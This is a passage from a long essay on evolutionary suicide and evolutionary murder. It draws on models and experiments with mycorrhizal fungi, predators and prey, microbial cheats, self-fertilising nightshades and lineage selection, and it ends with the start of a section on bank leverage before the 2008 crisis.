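Two species can also escalate against each other. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, simulated a plant and a fungus that lives on its roots. The plant is good at obtaining carbon and the fungus phosphorus, and each needs both. In each of ten steps, they gather nutrients and exchange some, then each grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of. Each can give the other part of the nutrient it specialises in, or take that same nutrient from the other. Their size after ten steps determines how many offspring they leave.

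Taking a nutrient that one already has in plenty helps only if the partner also takes. The plant has no use for the extra carbon, but losing it keeps the fungus small, and a small fungus takes less phosphorus from the plant. The figures in the following table are calculated from Grasso and colleagues' equations. Each partner starts at size 1 and can gather 80 per cent of what it needs of the nutrient it is worse at obtaining. Amounts given or taken are percentages of the giver's or taker's own size.

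| The fungus | The plant | Plant's size after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| gives 10% | gives 10% | 613 |
| gives 10% | gives nothing | 555 |
| takes 20% | takes nothing | 14 |
| takes 20% | takes 20% | 110 |
| takes 20% | takes 30% | 187 |
| takes 30% | takes 30% | 58 |

If the fungus shares phosphorus, a plant that stops giving in return ends up smaller, because the fungus grows less and has less phosphorus to share. But if the fungus takes from the plant, the plant does best by taking more. The same is true for the fungus, so both take more and more until one or both can't grow. Grasso and colleagues call this Darwinian extinction.

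The outcome depends heavily on where the partners start. Grasso and colleagues ran the model with 231 combinations of the two species' abilities to gather their weaker nutrient, for up to 2,000 generations. In 66 per cent of the combinations they found a stable state in which both species benefit, and in 8 per cent one that wavered between benefit and parasitism. In 25 per cent they found no stable state. In most combinations, partners that started out taking from each other could damage each other to extinction, and the range of starting points with this risk was wider when the partners were more self-sufficient.

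Real associations of this kind have lasted more than 400 million years. Plants and fungi can reward good partners and abandon bad ones. Grasso and colleagues deliberately left this ability out of the model to find out whether the partnership could survive without it, and they think including it might prevent the extinctions. The model is therefore better evidence that mutual benefit can be stable than that real partners have ever destroyed each other.

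### Evolutionary murder by prey

A plant that takes carbon from a fungus harms another species, and the plant suffers only because the fungus also harms it. In evolutionary murder, only one of the species harms the other.

*Coevolution of the Reckless Prey and the Patient Predator* (Berardo and Geritz, 2021) models what happens after a failed attack, when the prey hides and the predator waits for it to come out. Both the rate at which prey give up hiding and the rate at which predators give up waiting can evolve. Prey that hide longer are less likely to die, whatever the other prey do, so selection always favours more patient prey. Waiting benefits a predator only if it leads to a meal sooner than a new search would.

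Some populations evolve until predators leave at once, and others until predators never leave. In the remaining cases the predators die out because their strategy is a poor match for the prey's, and they either wait too long or leave too early. As they become rarer, selection on them weakens and they stop adapting, while the prey continue to change. Berardo and Geritz found that the prey's evolution always pushed the system past the point where the predators could survive, and they call the result "a sort of evolutionary murder". This extinction became more likely when they made the prey evolve faster.

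Evolution in the prey can also save a predator. *Indirect evolutionary rescue* (Yamamichi and Miner, 2015) describes how this works when defences reduce the prey's reproduction. If something reduces the number of predators, less-defended prey do better, and the remaining predators find them easier to catch.

Shang, Kasada and Kondoh (2024), in *Rescue or murder?*, asked which of the two happens when people fish for the predator. In their model a predator catches most when it is 20 times the size of its prey, and nets remove mainly the larger predators. They compared two extremes:

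- If predators can change size at no cost, they start out perfectly matched to their prey. Fishing makes them evolve to be smaller, which spoils the match. The prey then evolve to be larger, and the predators catch even less. In the simulation this pushed them below 5 per cent of their original density, the level that Shang and colleagues counted as extinction.
- If any change in size is ruinous for the predators, they stay as they are. Fishing reduces their numbers, and the prey, now in less danger, evolve back towards the size at which they breed fastest. That makes them easier to catch and helps the predators persist.

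So the same fishery can make the prey's evolution either harmful or helpful, depending on a property of the predator that managers may not have measured.

Whether prey harm their predator or themselves can depend on what else the predator eats. *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, by Vitale and Kisdi, extends an early model in which prey evolve to spend less time looking for food because feeding exposes them to attack. As the prey become harder to catch, fewer predators are eating and more are searching, so the danger to each prey animal rises and the prey's numbers fall. If other food keeps the predators abundant, the prey can cross a fold and die out. If the predators depend entirely on this prey, their numbers fall too, and there is no fold. Vitale and Kisdi also found an indirect form of suicide, in which the evolution of one prey species allows a second to move in, and its presence then makes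 the extinction possible.

Experiments have tested part of this. In *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, Hermann and Becks (2022) fed algae to rotifers, which are microscopic animals, and raised the rotifers' death rate. Undefended algae could then spread and save the rotifers. When most of the algae were defended at the start, the undefended type increased too late to save the rotifers, and they died out. The experiment therefore demonstrates evolutionary rescue and its limits, but not evolutionary murder.

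## Laboratory microbes whose cheats destroy their own group

In the experiment with algae and rotifers, the rotifers died out because a different species changed. Several laboratories have also watched microbe populations die out because of a change among their own members. These microbes depend on something they produce together, such as an enzyme that digests food outside the cell. A type that contributes less can spread at the expense of the contributors until too few contributors are left to sustain the population.

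Biologists call such a type a cheat and the contributors cooperators. The words refer only to effects on reproduction, since bacteria have no intentions. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a 2024 study of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, describes cheats that do worse than cooperators when each type is alone but better when the two are mixed. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* gives a further condition, that the mutation that spoils the cheat's contribution must also cause its advantage, so a strain that contributes little but grows fast for some other reason is not a cheat.

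### Three cheats and their fates

When *Myxococcus* cells run out of food, tens of thousands of them exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound called a fruiting body. As *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains, only a small minority turn into spores, which can survive starvation. The other cells die or remain as they were. A mutant that makes too little of a signal produces few or no spores in a pure culture, but it can produce more than its share of them when surrounded by cells that do make the signal.

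Such mutants are easy to obtain. Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998), in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution*, examined 12 populations after 1,000 generations in liquid culture. Food was always available, so the cells did not need fruiting bodies, and mutations that spoiled these did them no harm. Some of the strains from these cultures later proved to be cheats.

Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed cheats through repeated starvation. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's own account of the experiment, they mixed each of three genetically distinct cheats with the same cooperator, at 1 per cent cheats to 99 per cent cooperators. In each of five cycles, the bacteria grew in a rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates, and the surviving spores founded the next culture.

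In a later experiment, reported in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheat that made up 1 per cent of the cells before starvation made up about 25 per cent of the living spores afterwards. Each cheat cell had therefore left about 33 times as many spores as each cooperator. If that ratio held, cheats would make up 92 per cent of the spores after a second cycle and 99.7 per cent after a third. But the ratio has to fall, because a plate with almost no cooperators has almost no signal, and the cheats can't make spores without it.

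The mixtures in the 2003 experiment ended in four ways. In some, the cheats persisted at high frequency with little effect on the total population. In others, they persisted after a severe crash. In a third group, the crash eliminated the cheats and the cooperators survived, and in the rest the whole population died out. Since there were four outcomes but only three cheats, at least one cheat must have had different outcomes in different cultures.

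The total extinctions fit the definition of evolutionary suicide. The cooperators could survive starvation indefinitely on their own, but the cheats spread from rarity until the population could no longer persist. The cultures that lost only their cheats are closer to the collapse in the model of Dercole and colleagues, where the mutant that causes the collapse does not survive it. According to *MyxoEE-2*, some cheats and cooperators can coexist because a cheat's success depends on its frequency. A cheat that does well when rare can do worse than the cooperators when common. The loss of cheats results instead from the population crashes that cheating causes. If a crash leaves only a handful of spores, they may all be cooperators.

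*Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* examined how a cheat gains its extra spores by tracking a mutant that lacks one of the signals. In mixtures that started with at least as many mutants as ordinary cells, the mutants formed spores faster than ordinary cells between 30 and 42 hours after starvation began, and more of the ordinary cells burst or left the fruiting body. The mutants therefore gained late in development, after the mound had formed.

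### A cheat that became a cooperator

After the crash in one culture, a descendant of the cheat regained the ability to form fruiting bodies, an outcome the experimenters had not planned for. They named this descendant Phoenix.

Chen, Velicer and Yu (2017), in *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, describe the genetic change. The cheat differed from the cooperator by 14 mutations, which its ancestors had accumulated in liquid culture. In the cheat, a small RNA called Pxr, which stops cells from building fruiting bodies while they still have food, also remained active during starvation. Phoenix kept those 14 mutations and gained one more, a single changed letter of DNA that disabled Pxr.

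Phoenix produced more surviving cells than either of the original strains, as Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports, and *MyxoEE-2* adds that it displaced the original cooperator. The parent cheat could not cheat on it. Strains can become resistant to cheats in other ways too. In the *rpoB* experiment, the cheat that had reached 25 per cent of the spores lost its large advantage against three strains with a mutation in a different gene. Like strains without a working Pxr, those strains begin to build fruiting bodies before their food has run out.

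A crash can therefore create the conditions for a recovery, because once cooperators are scarce, a cell that can make spores unaided survives the next starvation while most of the cheats around it do not. But a mutation that allows this has to appear before the last spores are gone, and it is more likely to appear in a large population. Phoenix arose once, in an experiment designed for another purpose, so we can't infer from it how often populations would recover this way.

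### Yeast and its shared sugar

Baker's yeast cannot take in sucrose, so it releases an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell. Raj and Saini (2024) report in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* that about 99 per cent of these simple sugars drift away and feed any cell nearby. A cheat is a strain that lacks the invertase gene, so it eats the sugar without using resources to make the enzyme.

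The 1 per cent of the sugar that a producer keeps can let it outgrow cheats when sugar is scarce, but not when it is plentiful. Suppose that a cell's growth equals the square root of the sugar it gets, that a producer keeps 1 unit of sugar for itself, and that making the enzyme reduces its growth by 0.2 units. In a sparse culture, where each cell gets only 1 unit of shared sugar, the producer grows by √2 − 0.2, or 1.21, and the cheat by 1. In a dense culture, where each cell gets 99 units of shared sugar, the producer grows by 9.8 and the cheat by 9.95.

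Population size and cheat frequency therefore affect each other. In a dense culture, cheats spread, less sugar becomes available and the population shrinks. Producers have the advantage at the lower density, so their share rises and the population recovers. Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed this cycle directly in hundreds of yeast populations. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, populations with enough producers spiralled towards a state in which both types coexisted at high density. Populations that began with too few cells, too small a share of producers, or both, could not make enough sugar and collapsed.

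Some of the small populations collapsed even while the share of cooperators was rising. Selection similarly reverses in the Allee-effect model of body size once the population has fallen below the threshold, but too late to save it.

Cheats had little effect on the final density of the cultures that survived, and the harm they did appeared only under stress. Solar Daily's *Cheating favors extinction* (2013) reports that a yeast colony could support more than 90 per cent cheats, but that a sudden shock was then likely to destroy it. This may be because the colony had fewer cooperators to spare. Suppose a drop of culture holds 100,000 cells and needs 1,000 cooperators to make enough sugar. If all the cells are cooperators, the culture survives a hundredfold dilution. If 90 per cent are cheats, it has the same number of cells but only 10,000 cooperators, and survives a tenfold dilution at most.

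With more time, cooperators can evolve to compete better against cheats. Raj and Saini grew the two types together in six separate lines and moved 1 per cent of each culture to fresh sucrose every day. The lines began with equal numbers of each type. Cooperators fell to about 30 per cent of the cells after one day, but made up about 70 per cent after 200 generations. In all six lines, the cooperators had extra copies of DNA regions that contain genes for sugar transporters, which probably let them capture more of the sugar they released and share less of it. Raj and Saini call this privatisation.

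Cooperators also improved without cheats present. After Raj and Saini let cooperators evolve alone for 200 generations, they did better against the original cheats, reaching about half of the mixed culture. But sometimes the cheats adapt better. Raj and Saini cite an earlier experiment by Waite and colleagues with three engineered yeast strains, two cooperators and one cheat, in which the cheat often outcompeted the others and the population crashed.

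### A collapse in continuous culture

In most laboratory cultures, microbes grow until the food is gone and then stop. Cheats can halt this growth early, but the existing cells remain. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster argue in *Putting theory to the test* (2024) that this is one reason experimenters have so rarely seen an entire population disappear. Many have measured only the cheat's advantage and inferred its effect on the population.

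Lynn and colleagues therefore used a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh medium and loses culture at the same constant rate. Theirs held 100 millilitres and replaced 12 millilitres an hour. Cells that took longer than about six hours to double would be washed out faster than they multiplied.

Lynn and colleagues grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the bacterium must break down with enzymes it releases into the medium. The cheat lacked a working copy of *lasR*, a gene that lets cells respond to the chemical signal that switches on enzyme production. They ran two chemostats with cooperators alone and four with both types, each for about eight days. The mixed populations collapsed, while the populations of cooperators alone maintained a high density.

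Their mathematical model shows how this differs from the yeast. Let g be the growth rate of a cheat and Q the fraction of its growth that a cooperator gives up to make enzymes. With D for the rate at which the chemostat removes cells, here 0.12 an hour, the growth rates are

cheats: g − D

cooperators: (1 − Q)g − D.

The ratio of cheats to cooperators grows at the difference between the two, which is Qg. The cost Q depends on the density of cooperators, X₁:

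Q = q X₁ⁿ/(X₁ⁿ + Kⁿ),

where q is the full cost of production, K is the density at which the signal switches production on, and n sets how sharp the switch is. In a dense culture Q is close to q. In a sparse one it falls towards zero, because the cooperators stop making enzymes, but it never becomes negative. Selection against the cooperators weakens as the population declines and does not reverse, since the model gives producers no private share of the food. The switch also makes matters worse for a thinning population, which loses its enzymes just when it needs to grow.

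In an invented example, cooperating slows growth by 20 per cent and cells grow at 0.12 an hour, just fast enough to replace those that wash out. The ratio of cheats to cooperators then rises by 2.4 per cent an hour, or about a hundredfold in eight days.

The model predicted the fate of the populations but not how the frequency of cheats changed within them, which differed widely between the four vessels. Lynn and colleagues traced much of this variation to new mutations. The original cheats carried a gene for antibiotic resistance as a marker, so a cell that made no enzymes and had no resistance must have descended from a cooperator. They predicted from the pattern of frequencies that the original cheats had gained a further helpful mutation in two vessels, and that a new cheat had arisen from the cooperators in a third. They then isolated cells of the predicted types and compared their fitness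 with that of the first cheat by growing them against the original cooperator. They concluded that mutations which made cheats fitter account for the differences. They left the fourth vessel out of this test because it behaved differently.

Evolution during the experiment thus strengthened the cheats, the opposite of what happened with Phoenix and with Raj and Saini's yeast. The new cheat in the third vessel shows that cooperators can give rise to cheats that destroy them. However, the two vessels without added cheats were still dense after eight days, so any cheats that had arisen there had not yet done visible damage.

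### Extinction by growth alone

A population can also poison itself without any cheats. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, studied soil bacteria of the genus *Paenibacillus* that change the acidity of their medium as they grow. At high density, the bacteria changed the acidity so much that the whole population rapidly died. Better growing conditions could therefore drive a culture extinct, while a harmful substance such as an antibiotic could save it by keeping its density down.

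The extinction in this case results from the number of cells, not from one type displacing another, and every cell can be genetically identical. *Pseudomonas* on gelatin persists until someone adds a cheat, whereas a pure culture of *Paenibacillus* kills itself under the wrong conditions. Past selection for fast growth may help explain why *Paenibacillus* alters its medium so strongly, but the extinction requires no further selection. Selection would not easily prevent it either, because a mutant that did less damage to the medium would help every cell in the flask equally and gain no advantage over its neighbours.

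Mixing two healthy strains can also be fatal. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, starved nine spore-forming *Myxococcus* strains from distant places together in every possible pair. In most of the 36 pairs, the strains harmed each other and total spore production fell, in some cases to nothing. The death of a mixed culture therefore doesn't prove cheating unless one of the strains also does badly alone.

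### How far the results reach beyond the flask

The *Myxococcus* and *Pseudomonas* experiments show that selection among individuals can destroy a living population that would otherwise have survived. This is stronger evidence than the models of trees and fish. But the experimenters supplied the cheats, either by deleting a gene or by choosing strains that had already lost their social abilities under other conditions. The cheats also differ greatly from their parents. In the models of body size, a population approaches the boundary through many small changes, each of which has to be an advantage at the time, whereas a cell that loses its enzyme or its signal is already past the boundary.

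In *Manipulating multi-level selection in a fungal entomopathogen reveals social conflicts*, Erdos, Studholme and colleagues (2024) studied a fungus that kills aphids and that growers use against pests. They did not add any cheats. In one treatment, they started each round of infection with fungus from the first aphid to die, which was meant to favour rapid growth inside the host. Four lines died out because their spores failed to cause an infection within seven days, and four lasted all seven rounds. Erdos and colleagues consider the losses consistent with the spread of cheats. This is plausible, but they had also exposed the fungus to ultraviolet light to produce mutations, and ordinary harmful mutations could have caused the losses.

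Thorough mixing matters even more than the origin of the cheats. In a well-mixed culture, a cheat constantly meets new cooperators, and no neighbouring population can replace the culture when it fails. Many microbes live in clumps of close relatives, where a cheat is soon surrounded by other cheats. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which also builds fruiting bodies when it starves, a mutant that ruins cooperation in well-mixed laboratory groups fails to spread when the groups consist of close relatives, as they mostly do in the wild. Groups with many cheats leave far fewer spores than groups without them, so selection among groups can hold the mutant back.

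## Self-fertilising plants and selection among lineages

The harm that *Dictyostelium* cheats do to their group is visible after a single round of starvation, but selection among whole species would take millions of years to have a visible effect. Biologists have looked for it in flowering plants. Most flowering plants have both male and female organs, and many can fertilise themselves. Others reject their own pollen through a chemical system called self-incompatibility. Plants have lost this system many times, and selection among individuals often favours the loss.

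### Three gene copies for every two

Suppose every plant in a population outcrosses, meaning it breeds only with other plants. Each plant makes ten seeds, and its pollen fathers ten more on its neighbours. A seed carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so each plant passes on ten copies as a mother and ten as a father.

A mutant that fertilises all ten of its own seeds supplies both copies of a gene in each seed, or 20 copies. If its pollen still fertilises ten of its neighbours' seeds, it passes on 30 copies, whereas an outcrosser passes on 20.

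Inbred offspring often do worse because they are more likely to inherit the same harmful mutation through both pollen and egg. Let w be the success of a selfed seed relative to an outcrossed one. The mutant then passes on 20w + 10 copies, which is more than 20 if w is above one half. Selfing therefore spreads at w = 0.6, where the mutant passes on 22 copies, and disappears at w = 0.4, where it passes on 18.

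The threshold depends on how much pollen reaches other plants. A selfer that fathered no seeds elsewhere would pass on only 20w copies and could never gain. Selection favours selfing more readily when pollinators are scarce. Suppose outcrossers set only six of their ten seeds, and so father six on average. They then pass on 12 copies each. A selfer that sets all ten seeds and fathers six on other plants passes on 20w + 6, so it gains whenever w is above 0.3.

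Selfing can spread whether or not it benefits the population. If outcrossing plants leave 1.5 surviving seedlings each and w is 0.6, selfing spreads, and a population of selfers leaves only 0.9 seedlings per plant. On this arithmetic alone, selfing could destroy a population, as height did in the field of tall plants. But w may rise over the generations, because selfing exposes hidden harmful mutations to selection, which removes some of them. Biologists more often associate selfing with slower dangers. A selfing lineage tends to have less genetic variation with which to adapt, and mildly harmful mutations can build up in it.

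### The nightshade family

The nightshades, a family of about 3,000 species that includes the tomato, potato and tobacco, are good for studying these slower effects. Pollen must grow through a plant's style to reach the ovules, and in a self-incompatible nightshade the style makes a toxic enzyme. Pollen can neutralise the versions of the enzyme that other plants make but not its own plant's version. A mutation can break this system, and so can a doubling of the chromosomes. After a doubling, a pollen grain carries two versions of the relevant genes, which together can neutralise the enzyme of any plant, including its own.

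The loss appears to be permanent. Distantly related nightshades carry closely related versions of the incompatibility genes (Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues, 2019, *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*). This is strong evidence that the family's common ancestor had the system and that no lineage has regained it.

If lineages keep losing self-incompatibility and never get it back, something has to explain why so many still have it. Let q be the rate at which lineages lose it. Let r_I be the net diversification rate of self-incompatible lineages, which is the rate at which they split into new species minus the rate at which they die out, and let r_C be the same for self-compatible ones. If r_I − r_C is greater than q, the number of self-compatible lineages for each self-incompatible one settles at

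q/(r_I − r_C − q).

With invented values of 0.1 per million years for q and 0.3 for the difference in diversification, the ratio is 0.5, so the share of lineages with the system settles at two thirds. If the difference is only 0.05, that share falls towards zero. Selection among lineages can preserve outcrossing only if the difference in diversification is greater than q.

*Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, 2010) estimated these rates from the family tree of living nightshades and the breeding system of each species. Its method, BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), assumes that each lineage has a certain chance per million years of splitting, dying out or changing its breeding system, and that the chances of splitting and dying out may differ between the two systems. A computer then searches for the rates that would make the observed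 tree most probable. Extinct species are missing from the tree but still affect its shape, because a type that often dies out will have many young branches and few old ones.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated that self-compatible lineages split into new species more often than self-incompatible ones but died out even more often, so self-incompatible lineages had a significantly higher net diversification rate. They concluded that selection among species offsets the short-term advantage of selfing and preserves outcrossing. In UC San Diego's *Nightshades' Mating Habits Strike Uneasy Evolutionary Balance* (2010), team member Boris Igić says that long-term advantages to species can cancel a strong gain to individuals.

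### Doubts about the method

Five years later, Emma Goldberg co-wrote the main criticism of the method she had used. *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* (Rabosky and Goldberg, 2015) simulated traits that changed at random along the family tree of 87 living whale species, with no effect on speciation. A sound test should find a significant link between trait and speciation in about 5 per cent of such cases. BiSSE found a significant link in more than 77 per cent of the 400 simulations. On artificial trees that grew at the same rate everywhere, the figure was exactly 5 per cent.

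They then sorted birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles by the length of their Latin names. In each group, more than 69 per cent of the family trees they tested showed a significant link between name length and speciation rate. Among fishes, 60 of 61 trees did.

LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*, a textbook chapter, offers an explanation. In a real tree, some branches multiply faster than others for many reasons. The usual test compares a model in which the rates depend on the trait with one in which they are the same everywhere. Both models are wrong for such a tree, but the first tends to fit better, whatever the trait, because it allows some variation in the rates. The chapter argues that these results are not strictly false positives, since the simulated data never met the assumptions of the simpler model. That is a fair correction, but a better fit in this test is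 still weak evidence that the trait affects the rates.

Nightshades have lost self-incompatibility many times, so a single coincidence can't account for the 2010 result. But the repeated losses are weaker evidence of a real link than one might expect, because Rabosky and Goldberg found spurious links on real vertebrate trees most often for the traits that changed fastest. They couldn't fully explain this pattern.

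Later methods let speciation and extinction rates depend on a "hidden state", which stands for any unmeasured influence. The course text *SSE methods* credits this approach to Beaulieu and O'Meara (2016). It says that hidden states account for unrelated variation elsewhere on the tree, but that a single change in a trait can still produce substantial support for the idea that the trait affects these rates. Rabosky and Goldberg also devised a simpler test, *FiSSE*, which does not require fitting such a model.

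Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues, a team that again included Goldberg and Igić, reanalysed the nightshades using 651 species and models with hidden states, which represent an unknown factor. A model with only the unknown factor fit the tree far better than one with only breeding system, by 41 on a logarithmic scale on which 10 counts as strong evidence. Including both improved the fit by another 20, so breeding system still seems to matter, along with something else. Self-compatible lineages in one of the two hidden states multiplied faster than self-incompatible lineages in the other. They conclude that self-compatibility may not always be a dead end, and point to a fast-growing group of mostly self-compatible species in Australasia.

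They also cite studies of the primrose and evening primrose families in which outcrossing lineages seem to diversify faster. Sea lavenders show the opposite pattern. Some of them make seeds without fertilisation, and *Geo-Climatic Changes and Apomixis as Major Drivers of Diversification* reports that this is associated with higher speciation and net diversification, according to BiSSE, FiSSE and a method with hidden states. These seeds are clones, unlike selfed ones, but the lineages that make them have also given up outcrossing, with no obvious disadvantage so far.

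### A slow relative of evolutionary suicide

Even if the nightshade result is right, it shows at most a slower process related to evolutionary suicide. In both, a trait that helps individuals makes their lineage more likely to go extinct. But a self-compatible species may last a very long time and give rise to others. The analysis estimates average rates across many lineages and doesn't show why any one of them died out. A selfing species might die out because the climate changed and it had too little genetic variation to adapt. Selection for selfing would then have made the species vulnerable without pushing it past a viability boundary.

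Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists selfing, large body size in mammals and asexual reproduction in animals as examples of this kind of conflict. He regards evolutionary suicide as the most extreme form, and defines it broadly enough to include what Dieckmann and Ferrière call evolutionary deterioration.

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that adaptation alone destroyed a natural population. In their 2005 article *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, López-Sepulcre and Rankin trace the prediction that this can happen to a few highly mathematical models. Parvinen and Dieckmann's 2013 list of known demonstrations contains many models and one experiment, the *Myxococcus* study by Fiegna and Velicer.

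Evolutionary suicide would be hard to demonstrate in the wild. A biologist would have to follow the trait as it spread, show that it spread because it helped individuals, and then show that the population would have survived without it. In the laboratory, a culture of cooperators alone can serve as the comparison, but a wild population has no equivalent, and its habitat, predators and diseases will usually have changed too. Fossils preserve horns and bones, but they don't show how fast a rare mutant's numbers grew.

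*Evolutionary suicide* (2005) proposes the process as an alternative explanation for extinctions that biologists usually attribute to environmental change. It could well have contributed to some of them, but the proposal remains a hypothesis because there is no way to tell the two causes apart. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against it, since a population that destroyed itself is no longer there to study.

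### What normally prevents ruin

There are also good reasons to expect evolutionary suicide to be uncommon. The simplest is that most traits have disadvantages for the individual. Selfing stops spreading if inbred offspring do badly enough, and in Matsuda and Abrams's model, a steeper penalty for large size stopped individuals from evolving to be ever larger. But such a disadvantage protects the population only if it outweighs the individual's gain before the population reaches its extinction boundary.

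Resistance to cheats can also evolve, as it did in the Phoenix strain of *Myxococcus* and in the yeast that kept more of its own sugar, but only if the right mutation appears in time.

Spatial structure helps because it exposes individuals to the effects of their own type's behaviour. Suppose there are two groups of 100 microbes. Each cooperator's number of offspring is ten times the fraction of cooperators in its group, and each cheat leaves 20 per cent more offspring than a cooperator in the same group.

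| | Cooperators at the start | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of cheats | Cooperators' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 810 | 108 | 88% |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 108 | 8% |
| Both groups together | 100 of 200 | 820 | 216 | 79% |
| Two evenly mixed groups | 100 of 200 | 500 | 600 | 45% |

Cheats increase their share within each group, but the cooperators' overall share rises from 50 to 79 per cent because group A grows much more. In evenly mixed groups, their share falls to 45 per cent. Relatedness also favours cooperators, as it does in wild *Dictyostelium*.

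The benefit doesn't last if the groups never divide or mix again. Cheats would keep spreading inside group A until it resembled group B. Selection among groups can continue only if offspring keep founding new groups that differ from one another.

Some traits protect a species from evolutionary suicide only by accident. In the fish model of Hin and de Roos, cannibalism can keep selection from making one life stage so specialised that the species dies out. They assume that a body better suited to hunting the other species is also better at catching the young of its own. They fix the preference for cannibalism in the model, so it does not evolve to protect the population. Earlier work that they cite found that cannibalism helps predator and prey coexist if the young predators are the better competitors for the shared food. But if the prey are better, cannibalism weakens the predators' control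 over them and makes the predators less likely to persist.

### The need for many separate populations

Cheats might even save a population. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, modelled groups of cooperators and faster-breeding cheats. Each group splits in two when it reaches a fixed size. In the main version of the model, at most one group dies in each time step, and the probability that one does is fixed at μ, however many groups there are. A group with a larger share of cooperators than the others is less likely to be the one that dies.

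A small population is therefore in great danger. If μ is 0.5 and there are five similar groups, each has a 10 per cent risk of dying in each step, compared with 0.5 per cent if there are 100 groups. The number of groups grows only if a new group has a better than even chance of filling up before it dies, and slow-breeding cooperators may not manage this on their own. Cheats fill their groups sooner, so the groups multiply and each one's risk of dying falls. In some conditions, making the cooperators' contribution more valuable was not enough to prevent extinction, and the cheats had to breed faster.

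This result depends on how groups die. Babajanyan and colleagues found no such benefit in a second version, in which a group's survival did not depend on the make-up of the others. They defend the main version as the limiting case of a common situation in nature, in which outside dangers mainly affect the edge of a population, so a smaller fraction is exposed as the population grows. A simulated bacterial film in which only surface cells were at risk gave similar results.

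The cheats in Babajanyan and colleagues' model also differ from those that ruined the laboratory cultures. They breed faster than cooperators even when no cooperators are present, whereas *Pseudomonas* cheats on gelatin need the cooperators' enzymes to grow. The model leaves out this dependence, which makes cheating fatal within a group, so it does not show that cheats would have been harmless in those cultures. More generally, it suggests that a population divided into many groups can survive losing some of them.

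Suppose a species consists of 100 populations, and each century a ruinous type has a 5 per cent chance of taking over and destroying each one. About five populations die per century, and colonists from the other 95 can refill the empty sites. A species with only one population faces the same risk but has no source of colonists, so after 14 centuries it is more likely than not to be extinct.

The 100 populations are safe only if colonists refill sites at least as fast as the ruinous type empties them. The populations must also be separate, because colonists that carry the ruinous type can spread a failure in one place to the rest.

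Species are usually fewer and slower to replace than populations, which limits what selection among lineages can do. Jablonski notes that rates of change tend to fall at each higher level, from genes to individuals to species, and that most groups of related species have few members at any one time. In simulations he cites, with about four members per group on average, small groups were more likely to die out and to change in make-up by chance. For example, a flood could wipe out the only outcrossing species in a group of four nightshades. Jablonski also reports the opposing view that lasting trends in the fossil record are too rare for chance to be so important at this level.

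Selection among lineages also does not save any particular lineage from extinction. It changes which types are common among the survivors, and only after other lineages have died out. It cannot operate when there is only one population, or only one world economy.

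## Banks before the 2008 crisis

Firms have no offspring, so selection among them must work differently from selection among plants or microbes. The banks that borrowed heavily before the 2008 financial crisis are a useful case because we know what happened to them, while AI developers are still competing.

### How selection works among firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets keep the firms that make profits and remove those that make losses, whatever their owners intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not earn the highest possible profit. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, the cars still moving after a while will all be on that road, even though no driver knew where the petrol was.

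Some survivors are merely lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the loser of the first toss has drawn level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and the players in the lead could easily pass for experts. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to people who are bold and lucky rather than careful.

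Firms also copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. The economist Sidney Winter objected that this did not explain how a firm keeps up a successful practice or how rivals learn it. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) explains both through routines, such as a bank's usual way of deciding who gets a loan. AcaWiki's summary of the book likens routines to genes. A routine can outlast the staff who follow it, rivals can copy it, and it changes when they copy it badly or when a firm looks for something better.

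A risky routine can therefore become more common even if no cautious bank fails. Cautious banks may adopt it, or they may keep their own routines but lose importance as investors and skilled staff move to banks with higher returns. Failure is the closest equivalent to death in a biological population, but it was rare in banking. Alessandri and Haldane (2009), in *Banking on the State*, put the average attrition rate among US banks over the previous few decades at less than 0.1 per cent a year, against about 5 per cent for hedge funds. (This Haldane is Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, not the geneticist.) Even at 0.1 per cent a year, only about 2 per cent of banks would disappear in 20 years, which would barely change the proportion of cautious banks even if all those lost were cautious.

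### How borrowing raises returns

Leverage is the value of a bank's assets divided by its equity, the part of the funding that belongs to the owners. The bank borrows the rest from depositors and other lenders. Suppose several banks each have assets of 100 and earn 1 per cent on them after interest and other costs.

| Leverage | Equity | Return on equity | Equity after a 4% fall in asset values |
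|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 30% | −0.7 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 40% | −1.5 |

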